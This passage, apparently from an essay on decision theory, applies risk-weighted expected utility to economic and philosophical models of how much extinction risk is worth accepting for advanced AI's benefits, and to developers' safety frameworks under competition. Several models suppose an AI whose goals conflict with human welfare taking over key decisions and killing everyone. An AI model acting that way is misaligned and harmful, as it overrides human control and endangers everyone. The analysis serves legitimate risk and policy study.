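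Pettigrew argues that even donors who are not risk-averse may have to follow this advice, because most people are risk-averse and someone who chooses for them should give their caution extra weight. He does not recommend extinction, however, and leaves open whether to accept the conclusion or reject one of the premises.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that great caution, even if right, does not imply that anyone should hasten extinction. A donor could reduce the chance of a miserable future directly, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism. For the same reduction, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, under any attitude to risk. They also doubt that extinction could come about peacefully, and violent causes, such as war, would make a miserable future more likely. These are convincing objections to acting on the argument, but they do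 not affect its claim that a cautious person should prefer a painless extinction, if one were available, over humanity's present prospects.

They also show that REU can make a cautious person refuse to wait for a useful ability, much as it can make a developer refuse a free test. Suppose civilizations on two planets will both become utopias (100 points each) with probability 0.7 and dystopias (−100 each) otherwise. With r(p) = p², letting both continue is worth −4 and ending both is worth 0. Humanity can end its own civilization now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of allowing it to end the other too. Ending its own now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, even though waiting might let humanity prevent the other civilization's gamble, which REU values below zero.

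### People who may never exist

Mogensen's main objection is that respect for individual attitudes gives no guidance when a choice affects who will exist. To calculate a person's REU, we need to know her welfare in every possible outcome, but she has no welfare level in outcomes where she never exists. Assigning her zero welfare in those outcomes would solve the problem, but Mogensen finds it incredible that a nonexistent person has any level of welfare. Counting only people who are certain to exist would also work, but it would make respect for risk attitudes largely irrelevant to the long-run future.

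A more complicated solution calculates each person's REU assuming a given population exists, adds up the results for each population, and then applies REU across the possible populations. Mogensen tests it with three equally likely states and r(p) = p², using the following welfare levels.

| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Does not exist | 0 | 10 |
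| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Does not exist, or 1 |

If Csaba does not exist in state 3, the three states have different populations, with welfare totals of 4, 10 and 10, and the gamble is worth 6.67. If he exists there with a welfare of 1, states 2 and 3 have the same population. The method then applies the risk function to each person's prospects within those two states, which reduces their combined value to 5.25, and applies it again across populations, which reduces the gamble's value to 4.56. Adding a person with a life worth living makes the gamble much less valuable because the method discounts for the same risk twice.

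Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add a version of the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect which people come to exist. In their example, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other.

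She could avoid this circle by judging each option only by the risk attitude of the child it would produce. But suppose the child would face the same gamble in either place, and would love risk if raised in the city but be cautious if raised in the suburbs. The city child would value the gamble more, so under this rule she should move to the city even if life there would be slightly worse for the child however the gamble turned out.

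Buchak's cautious default avoids the circularity because it assigns the same risk attitude to everyone whose attitude is unknown, whoever comes to exist. But the default then needs a justification other than respect for particular people, and it still doesn't define the prospects of someone who may never exist. These problems are much less serious when a release mainly affects people already alive. The developer can also ask some of them how much risk they would accept, and on what conditions.

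## How risk attitudes change the case for releasing AI

Three published models calculate how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of advanced AI. Depending on the assumptions, the highest acceptable risk ranges from 97% down to about one in 100,000. All three models maximize expected utility, so they satisfy the independence axiom, and they represent caution with a curved utility function. Their results differ mostly because of different assumptions about what AI would provide and how to value a year of life. A rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, such as Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU), changes some of these risk limits much more than others.

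### Extinction risk in exchange for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society that chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once. If the AI runs for T years, humanity survives with probability e^(−0.01T), in which case consumption rises to e^(0.1T) times its present level.

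Another year of use is worthwhile until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10 here. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is currently worth roughly 6 years of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

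How quickly the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption depends on the curvature of utility, which economists often measure by a coefficient, γ. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. This takes 40 years of AI use and carries a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. If γ is 3, the acceptable risk is 2%. The acceptable risk drops sharply because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1, so even unlimited wealth adds only limited welfare.

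If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below 6, so society should never run the AI, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the one-in-three result is an illustration, not an estimate of what people should accept.

In his second model, society either adopts AI permanently, facing a single extinction risk at the start, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

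| Benefit of AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and a life expectancy of 200 years | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

For a cautious society, doubling life expectancy matters far more than infinite wealth. Extinction and medicine both change how long people live, so the falling value of extra consumption hardly affects the comparison between them. Giving more weight to the future strengthens this effect. With infinite consumption, γ at 2 and a much lower discount rate, the limit on acceptable extinction risk falls to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect mortality but rises to 91% if AI doubles life expectancy.

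Jones's first model in *The AI Dilemma* favors AI by assuming that the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Houlden (2024) extends the model by assuming 2% annual growth instead, so stopping the AI sacrifices less growth. With nearly logarithmic utility, this shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15 and cuts the total extinction risk from about 31% to 14%. Houlden also considers a six-month pause for safety work that reduces the annual risk by 5% or 10% of its value. Because the pause also delays growth, it increases welfare in only a few cases, all with low utility curvature. The model seems too simple to settle whether a real pause would be worthwhile, but it shows that a cautious attitude alone doesn't guarantee that it would be.

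### What a year of life is worth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious results. They compare 1.75% growth without transformative AI, which could do all economically valuable work, with growth of up to 40% after such an AI takes over key decisions. If its goals conflict with human welfare, everyone dies immediately. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, a planner who decides for everyone would accept a 45% risk of extinction if the curvature is 1. The limit is 0.28% if the curvature is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

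At the same curvature of 2, Jones's limit for 10% growth was more than 4,000 times higher than Growiec and Prettner's. The gap comes mainly from how much better each model assumes life today is than death. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. Their results are consistent with present consumption being about 47,000 times that minimum. If utility is sharply curved, people at that level are already so close to maximum utility that growth can add almost nothing.

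This assumption also implies an implausibly high value of life. At a curvature of 2, one year of life is worth about 47,000 years of present consumption, compared with the 6 years that Jones takes from American data. The last column below shows the limits recalculated with Jones's figure and everything else unchanged.

| Curvature | Published limit | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Limit if the value is 6 |
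|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

Greater curvature still makes the planner more cautious, but the highest extinction risk the planner would accept no longer falls almost to zero. The published figures are therefore poor evidence that ordinary risk aversion rules out nearly any extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner also argue that society should spend much more on AI safety. That conclusion depends less on whether utility has a ceiling, since they report a high willingness to pay for safety even without one.

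The timing of extinction matters too. With logarithmic utility, the model's planner would accept guaranteed extinction 42 years after the AI takes over in exchange for 30% growth until then. With a curvature of 1.5, extinction would have to be at least 196 years away. These results depend heavily on discounting, because at 3% a year, welfare a century from now counts about 5% as much as welfare today. Someone who thinks future people's lives matter as much as present ones would reject that trade whatever their attitude to risk.

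### Longer lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because people who don't play are safe. He thinks a better comparison is risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. In it, superintelligence either kills everyone at once or keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below 97%. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

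The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching. A developer who can wait for safety research should usually demand a much lower risk. In Bostrom's next model, waiting reduces the risk at a steady rate while people continue to die of other causes. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

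(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these results for an initial risk of 50%.

| Annual reduction in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

Waiting is longest at the intermediate rate. Slow progress makes waiting pointless, and fast progress soon makes it unnecessary.

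Other refinements change the launch date but not the general conclusion. With 10% annual progress, discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Bostrom then assumes that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics, which brings the wait to a little over eight years. This coefficient applies to years of life, so it is not directly comparable to the coefficients of 1 to 3 for consumption in the other models.

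Safety progress may also speed up once researchers can study the finished system. Bostrom therefore often favors building the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In some of his scenarios, he even favors accelerating development so that this faster safety work can start sooner. Effective anti-aging treatments would justify longer delays, since fewer people would die in the meantime, while a more dangerous world would justify shorter ones.

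He also considers a version with tests, in which the system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, averaging 50%. The first test comes after safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, to an average of 40%, and the probability of failing equals the risk. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the average to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best plan is to launch sooner after repeated passes and later after failures, which does better than launching on any date fixed in advance. Tests before release only help if the people in charge act on the results.

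### Objections to Bostrom's model

Bostrom's best-known opponents on this question, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, think disaster from superintelligence is almost certain and want a global ban. Under the simplest model, launching is also a mistake if the risk is above 97%. Much of this disagreement is therefore about how likely disaster is and whether safety research can make it less likely, rather than about attitudes to risk.

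Bostrom's model has a more fundamental limitation, which he acknowledges and leaves for later work: it omits future generations. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a random 10% of people. Jones makes the same assumption but notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that this could justify lower limits. Growiec and Prettner suggest this is partly because a person who risks only their own life can still leave children behind, whereas no one's descendants would survive human extinction.

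Averaging also obscures conflicts among people alive today. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with 10 years left would gain from launching at any risk below 67%, while someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to people who are worse off favors an earlier launch, because many of them are old or sick. However, an earlier launch exposes younger people to a risk that is bad for them by their own standards.

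Bostrom does not treat his results as a case for any particular policy. He warns that a pause could move AI development to less cooperative countries, make it more secretive or turn into a permanent ban. These risks are reasons to doubt that a government could impose the best delay even if it knew what that was.

### Giving extra weight to extinction

REU is easy to apply to Bostrom's simplest model, though he does not use it. With r(p) = p², a launch that succeeds with probability 1 − x is worth (1 − x)² × 1,400 years, so it is better than the 40 years expected without a launch when x is below 83%. If success means 60 years, the limit is 18%. The limits are the same if REU is also applied to the variation in individual lifespans, because under Bostrom's constant death rates REU halves the value of both life expectancies.

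The next table makes the same change to the other models, treating each future without extinction as a single outcome.

| Model | Limit under expected utility | Limit with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1,400 years against 40 | 97% | 83% |
| Bostrom, 60 years against 40 | 33% | 18% |
| Growiec and Prettner, curvature 1 | 45% | 26% |
| Jones, curvature 2, 10% growth and longer lives | 29% | 16% |
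| Jones, curvature 2, 10% growth only | 4.9% | 2.5% |

This rule roughly halves the acceptable risk when that risk is small, but lowers it by a smaller proportion when the benefit is enormous. In Bostrom's main case, the required chance of survival rises almost sixfold, from 3% to 17%, yet the acceptable risk is still 83%. An exponent of 2.58, which is near the most cautious attitude Buchak considers reasonable, lowers the limit to 75%. Lowering it to 10% would take an exponent of about 34. Someone who finds 83% absurd should therefore question the model's assumptions before looking for a more cautious risk function.

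The most important of those assumptions is that a successful launch is certain to bring the benefit. Suppose instead that success has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise gives them 60. Under expected utility, success is worth 194 years and the limit is 79%. With r(p) = p², the small chance of a very long life counts for much less. Success is then worth only 73.4 years, and the limit falls to 26%. Extra weight on the worst outcomes matters much more here because the case for launching depends on an unlikely benefit.

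Risk attitude also matters more when the developer can wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and life is twice as good after success, a developer who maximizes expected utility with a linear utility function should launch after 6.7 years, when the risk is 25%. With the probability weighting r(p) = p², the best time to launch is after about 12 years, when the risk is 14%.

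Jones's first model is especially sensitive to the rule. Squaring the probability of survival has the same effect as doubling the annual risk from 1% to 2%. A society with logarithmic utility then wouldn't run the AI at all, although it would otherwise accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Any exponent above 1.67 on the survival probability gives the same result.

These examples do not distinguish extra weight on bad outcomes from curved utility. When the choice is between a guaranteed number of years and a gamble on more years or death, r(p) = p² gives the same limit on acceptable risk as expected utility with the square root of years as the utility function. The two approaches give different results when there are other possible outcomes that the developer cannot affect, as in the release problem.

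Suppose there is an 89% chance that a regulator will block the launch, in which case everyone gets 40 years whatever the developer decides. Under expected utility, this doesn't change the limit on acceptable risk. With r(p) = p², however, the limit falls from 83% to 49%, because 40 years are now almost guaranteed and an attempted launch puts them at risk. If the chance of being blocked is 99%, the limit falls to 13%. If the regulator then allows the launch, the limit returns to 83%, so a developer who didn't commit to a plan may change their mind and launch.

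If a rival replaces the regulator, and the rival's system has an 89% chance of killing everyone whatever the developer does, the limit with r(p) = p² stays at 83%. A developer facing a 60% risk would therefore hold back when a regulator would probably block the launch but go ahead when a rival would probably cause a disaster anyway, which is the Allais pattern with extinction as the worst outcome.

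### The people who decide

The models calculate what a planner should accept on everyone's behalf, but a few people will probably make the decision, and their wealth may affect how much risk they choose. In Jones's first model, with γ at 2 and a 1% annual risk, use of the AI should stop when consumption reaches 1.57 times the present American average. This implies an acceptable extinction risk of about 11% for someone who now consumes half the average, 4% for someone at the average, and zero for someone who consumes twice the average.

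Wealth would therefore make technology executives more cautious than most people if they had the same utility function, but they may not. In an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones says that AI's designers may be more willing to gamble if they are unusually tolerant of risk. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the public behavior and careers of political leaders and AI executives point to exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, though they base this on impression rather than measurement. A founder who risked their savings on a company hasn't shown how they would weigh a risk to other people's lives, and competition can push even a cautious executive to release AI.

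### Rules that depend on rivals

Developers' published safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do, and on the safeguards required for a model that reaches one. These rules don't set an acceptable probability of disaster for a given benefit, so they reveal little about a developer's utility function or attitude to risk.

Some rules also allow a developer to relax a commitment when rivals proceed. Whether this makes sense depends on how the rival's actions affect the choice. The cautious developer for whom M has a utility of 95 would limit access if there were no rival. In version B, where a rival will probably cause an accident anyway, full release adds only one percentage point to the risk, compared with about nine without the rival. But the chance that full release produces G also falls in the same proportion, from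 91% to 10%, so limited access is still better under expected utility, by 0.45 units of utility.

A clause that permits release when it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk could easily lead to the wrong answer. It compares the added risk with the existing risk, when the developer should compare it with the added benefit. Savage's buyer was tempted by the car radio in the same way, because its price looked small next to the price of the car. A developer who follows REU could have a coherent reason to relax the rule in version B, but would have to defend giving the same added risk less weight because a rival is reckless.

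The case for relaxing the rule is stronger if the rival's model would do some of the same harm. Suppose that, whenever the developer's model is unsafe in wide use, there is a 50% chance that the rival's model would cause the same accident. Limiting access would then prevent only half as many accidents. In version B, full release still gains 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 from better results, but its expected loss from accidents falls from 0.95 to 0.475, making it slightly better than limited access.

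However, the rival may also provide some of the same benefits. If it would provide half of what the developer's full release adds, the gain from release falls to 0.25 and limited access is better again. With these numbers, the rival's release justifies relaxing the rule only if it would cause enough of the same harm without providing a similar share of the benefit. A rival that releases a model without safeguards does not necessarily meet that condition.

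A release can also make the rival more dangerous, for example by pushing it to cut back on testing. The rival's accident is then no longer a common consequence, because its probability depends on what the developer does. The original developer values M at 80 and prefers full release in version B by 1.2 points. If releasing raises the probability of the rival's accident from 89% to more than about 90.3%, limited access becomes the better choice. Growiec and Prettner describe this kind of competitive pressure, arguing that firms may give up human control over decisions to keep up with competitors that have already done so.

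In Bostrom's example of waiting under competition, a developer with a technological lead could use some of it for extra safety work, then reconsider when a competitor catches up. He prefers this to a government moratorium in some respects, because the pause would be less likely to become permanent. But he says that any current lead is only a few months, so this approach may not provide much time. If several developers have clauses that let them relax safeguards in response to one another, a single release could prompt others, and each developer would need to include that effect in its estimate of the risk.
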